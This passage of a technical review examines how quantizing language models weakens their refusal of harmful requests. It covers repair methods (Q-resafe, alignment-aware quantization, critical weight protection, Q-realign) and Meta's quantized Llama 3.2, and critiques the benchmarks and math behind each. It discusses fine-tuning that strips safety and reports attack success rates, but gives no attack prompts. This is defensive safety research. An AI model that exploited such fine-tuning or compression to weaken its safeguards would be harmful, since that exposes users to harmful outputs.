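Much of the damage therefore occurs at full precision. With ten examples, the quantized builds are 11 to 35 points worse than the 16-bit models, but with 100 examples the gap nearly closes for Gemma. That agrees with Le's finding that harmful fine-tuning damaged a quantized Llama no more than the original. The remaining gaps may not come from rounding, since the three methods also train the model differently.

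The Llama baselines match the full-precision results in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) almost exactly, although that study used different test prompts, a GPT-4 judge and a temperature of 0. If Chen and colleagues took the figures from that study, the Llama rows compare results from two different tests.

The audit includes no 16-bit control for the harmless examples. In the 2023 study, one pass through a harmless instruction set raised the full-precision Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%, close to the 16.9% that the audit reports for LLM-QAT. The training data and tests differ, so this comparison does not prove that fine-tuning caused all of LLM-QAT's loss of safety, but it could have caused most of it.

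It is also unclear how much harmless data was used in training. Chen and colleagues say in one place that they used ten UltraChat samples, and in another that they made a full pass through the 200,000-conversation version. Their reported training times of an hour or more fit the larger set much better.

### Building the preference pairs

Q-resafe begins by giving each prompt in a calibration set to both the original full-precision model and the quantized one. It labels the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's answer as dispreferred, so nobody has to write or rank answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that another well-aligned model could replace the original if it is unavailable.

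The preference labels depend only on which model wrote each answer. If both models refuse a harmful request, the quantized model's refusal is still labelled as the dispreferred answer. On harmless prompts, most pairs presumably contain no refusal, so training on them mainly makes the quantized model answer more like the original. The quantized model may start refusing again only as part of this broader return to the original's behaviour.

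### The DPO objective

The repair trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it to replace a more complicated procedure, in which developers first train a reward model on human preferences and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO adjusts the language model directly on pairs of answers. For one pair, the version in Q-resafe minimizes

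L = −log σ( β · log[π_Q(y_w|x) / π_Q0(y_w|x)] − β · log[π_Q(y_l|x) / π_Q0(y_l|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the dispreferred one. π_Q(y|x) is the probability that the model under repair assigns to an answer, and π_Q0(y|x) is the probability that the quantized model assigned to it before the repair. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

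Before training, the two models are the same, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was at the start and the dispreferred one less likely. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way influence each update more.

The setting β determines how closely the model has to stay to its starting point. Suppose training makes the preferred answer 100 times as likely as before and the dispreferred one a hundredth as likely. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.34, and there is much less to gain from further change. With β at 0.01, the value Chen and colleagues used, it falls only to 0.65, so the incentive to keep changing is almost as strong as at the start, and the restraint is weak. The starting point is the damaged quantized model, and staying close to it makes sense only because it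 has kept most of its useful abilities.

### Selecting and updating weights

Chen and colleagues want to change only the weights that matter for safety and leave the others alone. They score each weight as

score = |w · ∂L/∂w|

In this formula, L is the negative log-probability of an answer, and ∂L/∂w is how fast L changes as the weight w changes. The product estimates how much L would change if w became zero. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.10, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.05, so the smaller weight ranks higher. Q-resafe averages the scores over the calibration set and selects the highest-scoring fraction τ of the weights.

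By default τ is 0.6, so the method treats 60% of the weights as safety-critical. Wei and colleagues traced safety in the Llama-2 chat models to about 3% of the weights. The score also depends on the answers in the calibration set. If those are ordinary conversations, the method will mostly select weights that matter for ordinary conversation.

The update then takes the form

Q = Q0 + Quant(M ⊙ AB)

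Q0 holds the quantized weights and Q the repaired ones. A and B are two narrow matrices whose product AB has the same shape as the weight matrix, so training can adjust many weights through fewer numbers. M contains a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so unselected weights do not change. Quant rounds the change to the low-precision format.

How much this saves depends on the rank, which is the number of columns in A and the number of rows in B. A typical attention matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. At rank 128, A and B together have about 1 million entries. At rank 2,048 they have as many as the full matrix, so nothing is saved. Chen and colleagues give the rank as 2,048 in their main text and 128 in an appendix.

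A second discrepancy concerns how the mask works. In the step-by-step algorithm, masks limit which entries of A and B can change, but the final line adds the whole product AB to the quantized weights without applying M. Changing one entry of A can alter an entire row of the product, and changing one entry of B an entire column. Following the algorithm literally would therefore change weights outside the selection.

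Q-resafe rescores the weights every 1,000 training steps because the important ones may change during the repair. Five passes through 100 examples take at most 500 steps, so a run that short would use the first selection of weights throughout.

### Attack success after the repair

Chen and colleagues applied the repair to several kinds of quantized model. The first three rows below show common formats that need no fine-tuning, including FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. The starting rates for LLM-QAT and QLoRA come from the audit.

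| Starting method | Bits | Before repair (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8 | 8 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| NF4 | 4 | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| FP4 | 4 | 35.2 | 6.0 |
| LLM-QAT | 4 | 16.9 | 1.6 |
| QLoRA | 4 | 42.3 | 2.4 |

The repair removed most of the measured loss of safety in every case. Chen and colleagues list AQLM as a possible starting point but report no separate result for it. Their comparison of bit widths for Llama does not identify the starting method. In that comparison, the repaired model's attack success rate was 1.6% at 8 bits, 1.8% at 4 bits, 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. The best unrepaired method at 2 bits, LLM-QAT, had a rate of 36.9%. The repaired Gemma's rate was 10.1% at 4 bits and 9.8% at 8 bits, slightly above the original model's 9.2%.

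With the datasets designed to weaken safety, the repaired 4-bit models fulfilled 10% to 15% of requests, while the other fine-tuned 4-bit models fulfilled 45% to 96%. The comparison favours Q-resafe because the other methods trained on the unsafe answers in those datasets, while Q-resafe takes only the prompts and replaces the answers with the original model's, which are usually refusals. The openly harmful examples also come from AdvBench, the source of the test requests, and Chen and colleagues do not say whether they removed the overlap.

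For AWQ, they identified the safety-critical weights in the full-precision model, kept those at 16 bits and quantized the rest, without using DPO. At 4 bits, this brought Llama's attack success rate to within 1.3 points of the original's under all six sampling settings. At 8 bits, the rate was slightly below the original's in every setting.

However, such a model is hardly a 4-bit one. If the default share of 60% applies here too, it uses 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, plus the space needed to record which weights are stored at which precision. A model that keeps most of its weights unchanged should behave much like the original, so keeping only 3% at 16 bits, for about 4.4 bits per weight, would be a far more useful test.

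### Updating fewer weights

To find out whether the selection helps, Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that the repair updates in a 4-bit Llama.

| Share updated (%) | Attack success (%) | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |

The last row of the table, where the figure jumps to 42.2%, is the unrepaired model, although Q-resafe takes that jump as proof that identifying safety-critical weights is crucial. The table shows that updating more weights makes the model safer. It doesn't compare the selected weights with a random selection of the same size, so it doesn't test the score used to select them.

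MT-Bench scores also rise steadily with the share of weights updated and are highest when all of them are updated. This contradicts the reason for updating only selected weights, which was to preserve the model's usefulness. In this experiment, the only benefit of updating 60% of the weights instead of 100% is that it takes 0.9 fewer GPU hours.

### Cost compared with ordinary training

Chen and colleagues also compared Q-resafe with plain DPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on good answers. They applied all three methods to 4-bit Llama models, using their safety-patching data.

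| Starting method and repair | Attack success (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT, supervised | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| LLM-QAT, plain DPO | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| LLM-QAT, Q-resafe | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| QLoRA, supervised | 26.9 | 3.4 |
| QLoRA, plain DPO | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| QLoRA, Q-resafe | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Plain DPO made the models just as safe as Q-resafe did, so the safety gain seems to come from the preference pairs. Supervised training did much worse, perhaps because it never shows the model which answers to avoid. Q-resafe's advantage is that it takes only an eighth to a third as long as plain DPO. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the 1.2 hours reported for these runs, which made two passes through the Alpaca instruction set, is identical to the time reported for a single pass through UltraChat.

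The repair did little harm to general ability. After harmless training, the 4-bit Llama scored 69.7 on AlpacaEval, down from 71.4 for the original, and 7.14 on MT-Bench, up from 6.65. Gemma's AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 66.5 to 66.3, and its MT-Bench score rose from 6.25 to 6.75. Copying the original's answers should not make a model better than the original, so the extra training probably taught both models something besides safety. Chen and colleagues mention using GPT-based models to generate training pairs, which might explain the gain.

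These scores rule out a model that refuses almost everything, but Chen and colleagues did not measure over-refusal with a test such as XSTest. Their results also do not show how Q-resafe compares with other specialized repairs. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) include Q-resafe in a survey of repair methods and point out that researchers typically test each method on their own damaged model, with their own judge and baselines.

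The repaired 4-bit Llama takes 3.5 GB, as much as the LLM-QAT build and 0.7 GB more than the AQLM and QLoRA builds. At 8 bits the difference is 0.5 GB. Chen and colleagues list the same sizes for Gemma, which cannot be right, because a quarter of the original model's 17.1 GB is already 4.3 GB. The amount of extra storage Q-resafe needs is therefore uncertain. Wee and colleagues also object that its extra data and mixed precision give up some of the efficiency quantization is meant to provide.

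## Choosing the rounded values with safety in view

A developer can consider safety while choosing the rounded values, instead of repairing the model after quantization as Q-resafe does. GPTQ and AWQ use calibration data to find roundings that do little harm to a layer's output, and a developer can replace that goal with one that accounts for safety. Alignment-aware quantization is designed to preserve the changes that tuning made to the model, while critical weight protection leaves some weights unrounded. Q-realign goes further and uses quantization to restore refusals that earlier fine-tuning removed.

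### Transformations before rounding

Wee and colleagues proposed alignment-aware quantization in November 2025. It rounds both the weights and the activations to 4 bits, which is harder than rounding the weights alone because a few activations are far larger than the rest.

The method builds on OSTQuant, which reduces this problem with invertible transformations. A layer multiplies its activations X by its weights W. The transformation T changes both in ways that cancel out:

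XW = (XT)(T⁻¹W)

The transformation T combines scaling and rotation. Scaling shrinks some channels and enlarges the matching weights, while rotation spreads a large value over many channels. Suppose one of 4,096 channels has an activation of 64 and the others are zero. The 15 steps of a 4-bit format must cover a range of 64, so each step is about 4.3. A suitable rotation gives every channel a value of 1 or −1, which reduces each step to about 0.13. The program merges the transformations into the stored weights, so according to the paper they don't slow the model down.

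T affects the model's output only through rounding, so learning T means choosing among possible rounding errors. This makes sense as an intervention if Kaya is right that the error's pattern matters more than its size in determining which way refusal shifts.

### Pulling towards one model and away from another

OSTQuant chooses T so that the quantized model's predictions resemble those of the original. Wee and colleagues add a second reference, the base model from before tuning. For each position in the calibration texts, their method minimizes

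L = KL(p_tuned ‖ p_Q) over S_top − α · KL(p_untuned ‖ p_Q) over S_diff

Here p_Q is the quantized model's probability for each possible next token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p · log(p/q) over the tokens, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the tuned one, and the second, weighted by α, pushes it away from the untuned one.

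Each term covers only part of the vocabulary, and the method rescales the probabilities within each part to add up to 1. S_top contains the tokens to which the tuned model assigns the highest probabilities. S_diff contains the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the tuned and untuned models. Wee and colleagues used 500 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary for S_diff.

Take a harmful request and a vocabulary of four opening tokens, with two tokens in each set.

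| Opening token | Tuned model | Untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| I (as in "I cannot") | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sure | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Well | 0.05 | 0.05 |

S_top contains "I" and "The", and S_diff contains "I" and "Sure". The next table shows the loss for three possible quantized models, with α set to 0.75 and the other two tokens unchanged.

| Quantized model: "I" / "Sure" | Pull term | Push term before α | Loss |
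|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 / 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.404 | −0.30 |
| 0.70 / 0.10 (same as tuned) | 0 | 1.031 | −0.77 |
| 0.79 / 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.727 | −2.04 |

The push term reflects that "Sure" has become too likely in the first row, but the pull term barely does, because "Sure" is not in S_top. However, the loss keeps falling after the quantized model has reached the tuned model's probabilities, as long as the quantized model becomes even less like the untuned one. The paper includes a proof that the loss without token subsets is lowest when the quantized and tuned models match. That proof is mistaken, because the push term grows without limit as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero, and it outweighs the pull term.

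In practice, T can change only the rounding errors, which limits how far the model can drift. The problem still appeared when Wee and colleagues applied both terms to the whole vocabulary with α at 1, and perplexity rose to about 69,000. Perplexity stayed at 8.43 when they restricted the push to S_diff.

The calibration texts are ordinary and include no special safety examples. On such texts, the tuned and untuned models probably differ mostly in style and format. The method preserves whatever tuning changed, not just refusal.

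### The gain on SafetyBench

The largest improvement was in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the method with others that round both weights and activations to 4 bits, including SpinQuant, which also learns rotations. The task average covers 11 tests of reasoning, common sense and language.

| Version | Perplexity | SafetyBench (%) | Task average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 16-bit | 6.1 | 50.3 | 67.2 |
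| Tuned, 16-bit | 7.2 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| GPTQ | 60.8 | 36.6 | 36.5 |
| SpinQuant | 8.6 | 54.9 | 64.6 |
| OSTQuant | 8.3 | 57.5 | 65.3 |
| Alignment-aware | 8.4 | 60.1 | 65.5 |

Alignment-aware quantization recovers about half of the SafetyBench points that OSTQuant loses. MMLU, which measures general knowledge, fell from 68.3 to about 62.7 with either method, so more accurate rounding alone does not explain the safety gain.

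Its size is less certain. The score of 60.1 is the highest the method reached under any of the settings Wee and colleagues tried, and they compared those settings on SafetyBench itself. The score was 58.1 with α at 0.5 and 59.0 with α at 1. Matching the tuned model's whole distribution, with no push, gave 58.0. In the other four models, the advantage over OSTQuant was less than one point, and in three of them the task average was 0.4 to 1.1 points lower than OSTQuant's.

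SafetyBench is also a poor test of refusal, since the refusal-ablated Llama that Kharinaev and colleagues tested scored as well on it as the original. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, found that the score can also fall sharply while a model still refuses harmful requests. When they quantized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ, its SafetyBench score fell from 76.5 to 34.7, roughly the level of guessing, but the share of harmful instructions it fulfilled on another test rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. The quality of its ordinary replies hardly changed.

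Wee and colleagues did run one test of free-text replies, using AdvBench requests with Qwen2-7B. They report that alignment-aware quantization gave the best combination of low attack success and high SafetyBench score. This evidence is more relevant, but they report it for only one model and not for Llama-3.1-8B. They also did not measure over-refusal, which matters because the loss rewards a model for moving beyond the tuned model's behaviour.

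The method adds little computing time. Quantizing Llama-2-7B took about 26 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with 22 for OSTQuant. But it needs the untuned model, which some developers do not publish. Wee and colleagues have not tested it on builds that round only the weights, which most people run on phones and laptops. Quantization usually harms these builds less, so the method may help them less.

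### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

Critical weight protection, which Al Hakim and colleagues proposed in January 2026, identifies weights that matter for safety and fairness, keeps them at 16 bits and quantizes the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. It does not change the rounding itself.

To find these weights, the method measures how sensitive a loss is to each one. The sensitivity I is the average squared gradient over 128 examples. The method then calculates

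score = (I_fair − β · I_text) + (I_safe − β · I_chat)

The two terms with β subtract the weight's importance for ordinary tasks, measured on Wikipedia text and on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions with answers. I_safe is measured on AdvBench and I_fair on StereoSet, which pairs a stereotypical sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype. The fairness loss is the difference in how well the model predicts the two sentences.

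Suppose one weight has sensitivities of 3 for fairness, 5 for safety and 2 on each ordinary dataset. With β at 1, it scores (3 − 2) + (5 − 2) = 4. A second weight with sensitivities of 6, 8 and 9 scores (6 − 9) + (8 − 9) = −4. The second weight matters more for both fairness and safety than the first, but the method would protect the first weight first because the second matters even more for ordinary text.

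AdvBench pairs each harmful request with a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is", and includes no refusals. If the safety loss uses those openings, the method measures which weights control compliance rather than refusal. That could still work, because squaring the gradient discards its sign and the same weights may control both.

By default, the method protects 60% of the weights. As in the estimate for Q-resafe's version of AWQ, this averages 11.2 bits per weight, plus up to one bit to record which weights are protected. An 8-billion-weight model would take about 11 to 12 GB, compared with 16 GB for the original, 8 GB at 8 bits and a little over 4 GB with plain AWQ. Al Hakim and colleagues do not measure memory or speed.

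The protected model is therefore larger than an ordinary 8-bit one, which already preserves safety well. In the paper's own tests, 8-bit quantization with LLM.int8 changed the share of safe replies by at most 3.6 percentage points in any model or language. Critical weight protection would have to work with far fewer protected weights to be useful.

### Results in English, Korean and Arabic

The researchers tested three chat models. For attacks in English, they generated replies to 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI set under 49 sampling settings and kept the most harmful reply to each request. Plain AWQ still made little difference. The attack success rate went from 9.3% to 8.7% for Gemma-7B, from 9.7% to 9.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 12.7% to 14.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Each change amounts to at most four requests.

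This result contrasts with the audit behind Q-resafe, which tested the same Gemma model with a similar worst-case procedure and found that AWQ added an average of 6.2 points. The requests came from different datasets, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that AWQ alone caused those losses.

With 60% of the weights protected, the rates of harmful replies were 9.3% for Gemma, 7.3% for Llama and 10.0% for Qwen. Llama gave five fewer harmful replies than with plain AWQ, which could easily be chance. Qwen gave 12 fewer, which is more encouraging.

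The most striking results come from MultiJail, which has 315 unsafe prompts in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid, meaning nonsensical or unrelated to the request. The table shows the percentage of safe replies from the original model, the plain AWQ build and the protected AWQ build, in that order.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
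| Gemma-7B | 92.9 / 93.7 / 92.5 | 50.9 / 45.3 / 54.5 | 57.1 / 56.0 / 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3 / 80.6 / 90.3 | 15.2 / 9.6 / 66.1 | 31.9 / 24.7 / 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1 / 87.7 / 88.6 | 81.3 / 80.2 / 90.1 | 81.4 / 77.6 / 89.1 |

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization harms safety more outside English and that protection reverses the harm, but the invalid replies complicate both conclusions. In Arabic, Llama's AWQ build gave fewer safe replies than the original, but unsafe replies also fell, from 21.4% to 11.1%, while invalid replies rose from 46.0% to 63.8%. The same happened in Korean, where unsafe replies fell from 26.3% to 22.4% and invalid ones rose from 58.1% to 67.6%. Quantization made Llama less coherent in these languages, so the drop in safe replies doesn't show that it became more willing to help with harmful requests.

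Gemma's rate of unsafe replies in Korean rose from 40.8% to 45.0%. The rate for Qwen's AWQ build was about one percentage point higher in both Korean and Arabic, too small a difference to distinguish from the variation between runs.

Llama's jump to 89.1% safe replies in Arabic is hard to explain as a recovery of safety. At most 10.9% of the protected build's replies can be invalid, so it must have stopped producing most of the nonsense that the unquantized model produced. Keeping 60% of the weights unchanged and rounding the others should not make a model much better at Arabic than its original. A difference in the prompt format or the software could, as may have happened in Kadadekar's audit. The paper also lists the same Arabic figure, 89.101%, for Llama and Qwen, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. It does not report separate figures for the protected builds' unsafe and invalid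 replies, which would help to settle the matter.

Protection did not visibly reduce the quality of ordinary replies. On AlpacaEval, Llama scored 66.8% originally, 72.0% with AWQ and 74.4% with protection. Rounding should not improve a model, so the higher scores suggest noise or a change in the set-up. None of the tests measured over-refusal. A model that gives safe replies to 89% of unsafe prompts, up from 32%, could well be refusing more harmless prompts too.

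### Bias and the choice of weights

The method had little bias to correct in these tests. On StereoSet, an unbiased model prefers the stereotypical sentence half the time. The original models and their AWQ and protected builds all scored between 48.8% and 51.1%. On a question-answering test in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, the bias scores of these models stayed within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from −1 to 1.

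On CrowS-Pairs, another test with paired sentences, the original models did choose stereotypical sentences more often, at 61% to 65% of the time in English. With protection, the rate was 1.0 point lower than with plain AWQ in Gemma, 1.6 points lower in Qwen and 0.2 points higher in Llama.

The largest apparent repair was on Jigsaw, which tests whether a model can separate toxic comments from harmless ones that mention the same social groups. Random guessing scores 0.5. AWQ lowered Gemma's score from 0.487 to 0.412, and protection raised it to 0.477. Since the original model did no better than guessing, we can learn little about fairness from this recovery.

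Protecting fewer weights worked about as well. With only 20% of Llama's weights kept at 16 bits, an average of 6.4 bits per weight, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 6.7%, slightly lower than with 60% protected. However, the SafetyBench score fell from 75.7 to 73.8. Such a model would be smaller than an 8-bit one, even with an extra bit per weight to record which weights are protected.

It remains unclear whether the scoring formula picks the right weights. Al Hakim and colleagues compared it with the score that Q-resafe uses. With 20% of the weights protected, their formula did better on HEx-PHI (6.7% against 9.3%), but Q-resafe's score did better on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 instructions that models should refuse (3.4% against 4.8%). When they reversed the fairness formula to protect the weights that matter most for ordinary text, Gemma's preference for stereotypes on StereoSet rose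 to 51.6%, compared with 50.5% for plain AWQ. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and comes from one test. The paper does not include the obvious control, which is to protect a random 20% of the weights.

### Restoring safety lost in fine-tuning

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, start from a model that has already lost much of its safety in fine-tuning. They want the quantized copy to behave *differently* from that model on harmful requests.

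The method relies on the clear separation between the activations that harmful and harmless prompts produce in a safety-tuned model. Fine-tuning blurs this separation, so Tan and colleagues record it beforehand by training a probe for each layer. Each probe is a linear classifier that calculates w · h + b from the layer's activations h, and a positive result classifies the prompt as harmful. Tan and colleagues train the probes on 500 harmless and 500 harmful instructions, and the probes classify more than 90% of held-out prompts correctly in every layer. Training takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the same probes can be used for any model fine-tuned from the same original.

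Q-realign then quantizes the fine-tuned model one layer at a time. It adjusts the scaling of the channels and the range beyond which it clips large weights, using a different objective for each kind of prompt:

harmless prompt: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

harmful prompt: λ · log(1 + e^−(w · ĥ + b))

Ŵ and ĥ are the quantized weights and activations. The first objective keeps the layer's output on harmless prompts close to the original, to preserve the model's abilities. The second moves the activations of harmful prompts to the harmful side of the probe's boundary, and λ sets its strength. If the probe gives a harmful prompt a value of −2, which wrongly classes it as harmless, the logarithm is 2.13. It falls to 0.69 on the boundary and to 0.13 at +2, so the second objective has less effect once a prompt is well inside the harmful region.

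The calibration set contains 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Unlike many other repairs, Q-realign needs no examples of safe answers to the harmful prompts. By default it quantizes both weights and activations to 8 bits. Ordinary rounding errors are small at 8 bits, so the clipping, which can change a few large weights considerably, probably accounts for much of the effect.

Tan and colleagues measured the harmful score, which is the percentage of AdvBench requests that get a harmful reply according to a trained classifier. They also measured accuracy on the task each model was fine-tuned for, or on MMLU for models trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table compares each fine-tuned model with its Q-realign copy.

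| Model and training data | Harmful score (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca only | 3.1 → 0.8 | 48.4 → 47.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% harmful | 40.4 → 7.9 | 48.0 → 47.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% harmful | 44.2 → 8.7 | 48.3 → 47.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, 20% harmful | 51.0 → 11.0 | 47.9 → 47.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment labelling | 56.5 → 12.7 | 94.1 → 93.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, school mathematics | 21.5 → 3.5 | 27.3 → 26.6 |
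| Gemma-2-9B, 10% harmful | 67.1 → 4.0 | 68.8 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10% harmful | 60.4 → 5.8 | 74.3 → 72.8 |

These reductions are far too large to be noise, and they appear in three model families. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. PTST, the best competing defence for Llama, leaves a safety instruction out of fine-tuning and adds it when the model is in use. Its harmful score was 15.0% in the test with 10% harmful data, compared with 8.7% for Q-realign, but PTST takes no extra computing time.

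Q-realign took 1.4 GPU hours for a 7-billion-weight model and 1.9 for the 9-billion-weight one on A6000 cards, and used 7 to 8 GB of GPU memory. On a faster consumer card, an RTX 4090, the smaller model took about 40 minutes. Fine-tuning that model had taken 14.5 hours. Because the method works on the finished model, a developer who discovers a safety problem late does not have to repeat the training.

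The results at 4 bits are weaker. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the setting closest to a typical phone build, Llama's harmful score was 13.6% and its accuracy fell by 2.9 points to 45.4%. With 4-bit activations as well, the harmful score dropped to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to guessing. Tan and colleagues rightly treat that low harmful score as meaningless, because the model had become incoherent.

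The mix of calibration prompts also matters. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the harmful score was 15.8%, almost twice the score with the default mix. With only harmful prompts, the score was extremely low, but the model again wrote incoherent text.

Some replies counted as safe at the default setting may be nonsense, because the second objective doesn't require a coherent reply to a harmful prompt and a classifier that looks for harmful content would count nonsense as safe. Tan and colleagues found more refusals after the repair when they decoded text from the model's intermediate layers. However, they detected these refusals with a list of phrases that includes "illegal", "creativity" and "awesome coffee", so some of them may not be refusals.

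The larger gap is over-refusal. The paper reports no results on XSTest or a similar set, and its accuracy tests contain few harmless questions that sound harmful. The probes were trained on ordinary instructions from Alpaca as the harmless prompts and on harmful prompts from BeaverTails. A probe could therefore separate the two partly by topic or style, and classify a harmless question about killing a computer process as harmful.

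### The three methods side by side

Each method was evaluated with a different safety test and from a different starting point. Alignment-aware quantization starts from OSTQuant's build, critical weight protection starts from a plain AWQ build, and Q-realign starts from a model damaged by harmful fine-tuning. A large improvement from Q-realign therefore does not show that it is the better method for an ordinary chat model, which has far less safety to recover. Using the same benchmark would not be enough to make the figures comparable. The same unquantized Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench for Wee and colleagues and 76.5 for Al Hakim and colleagues, who used only the English questions.

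In the table, an asterisk marks safety changes that cannot be compared with those in any other row. The two Q-realign rows can be compared with each other. Accuracy cost is the accuracy lost relative to the 16-bit model, and only the Q-realign rows use the same accuracy test.

| Method and model | Data needed | Precision | Safety measure | Safety change | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
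| Alignment-aware quantization, Llama-3.1-8B | General text, plus the untuned model | 4-bit weights and activations | SafetyBench score, higher is safer | 57.5 → 60.1* | 2.5 points, 11 tasks |
| Critical weight protection, Llama-3.1-8B | 128 examples from each of four datasets | 60% of weights at 16 bits, the rest at 4 | HEx-PHI attack success (%), lower is safer | 9.0 → 7.3* | No loss on AlpacaEval |
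| Q-realign, Llama-2-7B with 10% harmful data | 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, plus the probes | 8-bit weights and activations | AdvBench harmful score (%), lower is safer | 44.2 → 8.7 | 0.5 points, MMLU |
| Q-realign, same model | Same | 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | Same | 44.2 → 13.6 | 2.9 points, MMLU |

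## Training a model so that its safety survives compression

Q-resafe and Q-realign both start from a finished model. A developer who controls the training can act earlier, either by simulating the rounding while the model learns to refuse or by making refusal less sensitive to changes in the weights.

### Meta's quantized Llama 3.2

Meta simulated the rounding for some of its phone versions of Llama 3.2, which it released in October 2024. It made a build called QLoRA for each of its two smallest chat models, which have 1 and 3 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) gives the order of training:

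1. Meta starts from a 16-bit checkpoint that has already learned from example replies (supervised fine-tuning).
2. It runs another full round of this training while simulating the rounding.
3. It freezes the weights and trains 16-bit adapters in every layer, again on example replies.
4. It trains the weights and adapters together with DPO, the preference training that Q-resafe also uses.

Preference tuning comes last, presumably with the rounding still in place, so it can correct for any effect the rounding had on refusal. Because of this order, the QLoRA build is not a compressed copy of the published 16-bit chat model. The two learned from the same data, but each apparently went through its own preference tuning, so a safety test of the 16-bit model does not test the QLoRA build.

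Meta also released builds made with SpinQuant, a post-training quantization method that needs only a small set of Wikipedia texts. Both kinds of build store most weights at 4 bits in groups of 32 and round activations to 8 bits. Meta's model card, reproduced in ModelCloud's *Llama3.2 1B Instruct*, compares them with the 16-bit models and with a plain post-training quantization build that Meta did not release. Each table cell lists the 1B model's score first, then the 3B model's.

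| Test | 16-bit | Plain | SpinQuant | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 49.3 / 63.4 | 43.3 / 60.5 | 47.3 / 62.0 | 49.0 / 62.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 59.5 / 77.4 | 51.5 / 73.9 | 58.4 / 73.5 | 55.6 / 75.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 44.4 / 77.7 | 33.1 / 72.9 | 40.6 / 75.7 | 46.5 / 77.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.6 / 48.0 | 20.5 / 44.2 | 25.3 / 45.3 | 31.0 / 49.2 |
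| Tool use (BFCL) | 25.7 / 67.0 | 14.3 / 53.4 | 15.9 / 60.1 | 23.7 / 63.5 |
| Tool use (Nexus) | 13.5 / 34.3 | 5.2 / 32.4 | 9.6 / 31.5 | 12.5 / 30.1 |

QLoRA recovered all of the lost performance in mathematics and most of the lost performance on knowledge tests. Its mathematics scores are slightly above those of the 16-bit models, so the extra rounds of training may themselves have helped. However, the 1B model followed instructions better with SpinQuant than with QLoRA, and the 3B model did worse on Nexus with QLoRA than with plain rounding.

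For the 1B model, QLoRA took 1,300 GPU hours and SpinQuant took 1.7. The difference is large for an outside developer but small for Meta, which had spent 370,000 GPU hours training the original. On an Android phone, the 1B QLoRA build generated 45.8 tokens per second, compared with 19.2 for the 16-bit version, and its file was about half the size.

There is much less evidence on safety. Meta's announcement says the quantized builds meet the same safety requirements as the originals, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says this is because Meta trained and evaluated them with its own data and frameworks. Neither document reports refusal, attack success or over-refusal rates for any quantized build, and none of the benchmarks in the model card's comparison measures refusal. The card describes red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) only for Llama 3.2 in general. It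 also warns that systems built on small models will balance safety and helpfulness differently, and recommends adding a filter such as Llama Guard 3-1B.

Meta's reason is also weaker for SpinQuant, which involves no safety data. The QLoRA builds may well refuse as reliably as the originals, but Meta has not published figures to show it. The losses Chen and colleagues found with QLoRA do not settle the question either, because their version trained only the adapters.

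### Fine-tuning a model that is already quantized

Many developers adapt a quantized model to a task by freezing its weights and training adapters. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that a quantized model loses safety more easily during this training than a full-precision one does, and attributes two separate problems to the rounding error.

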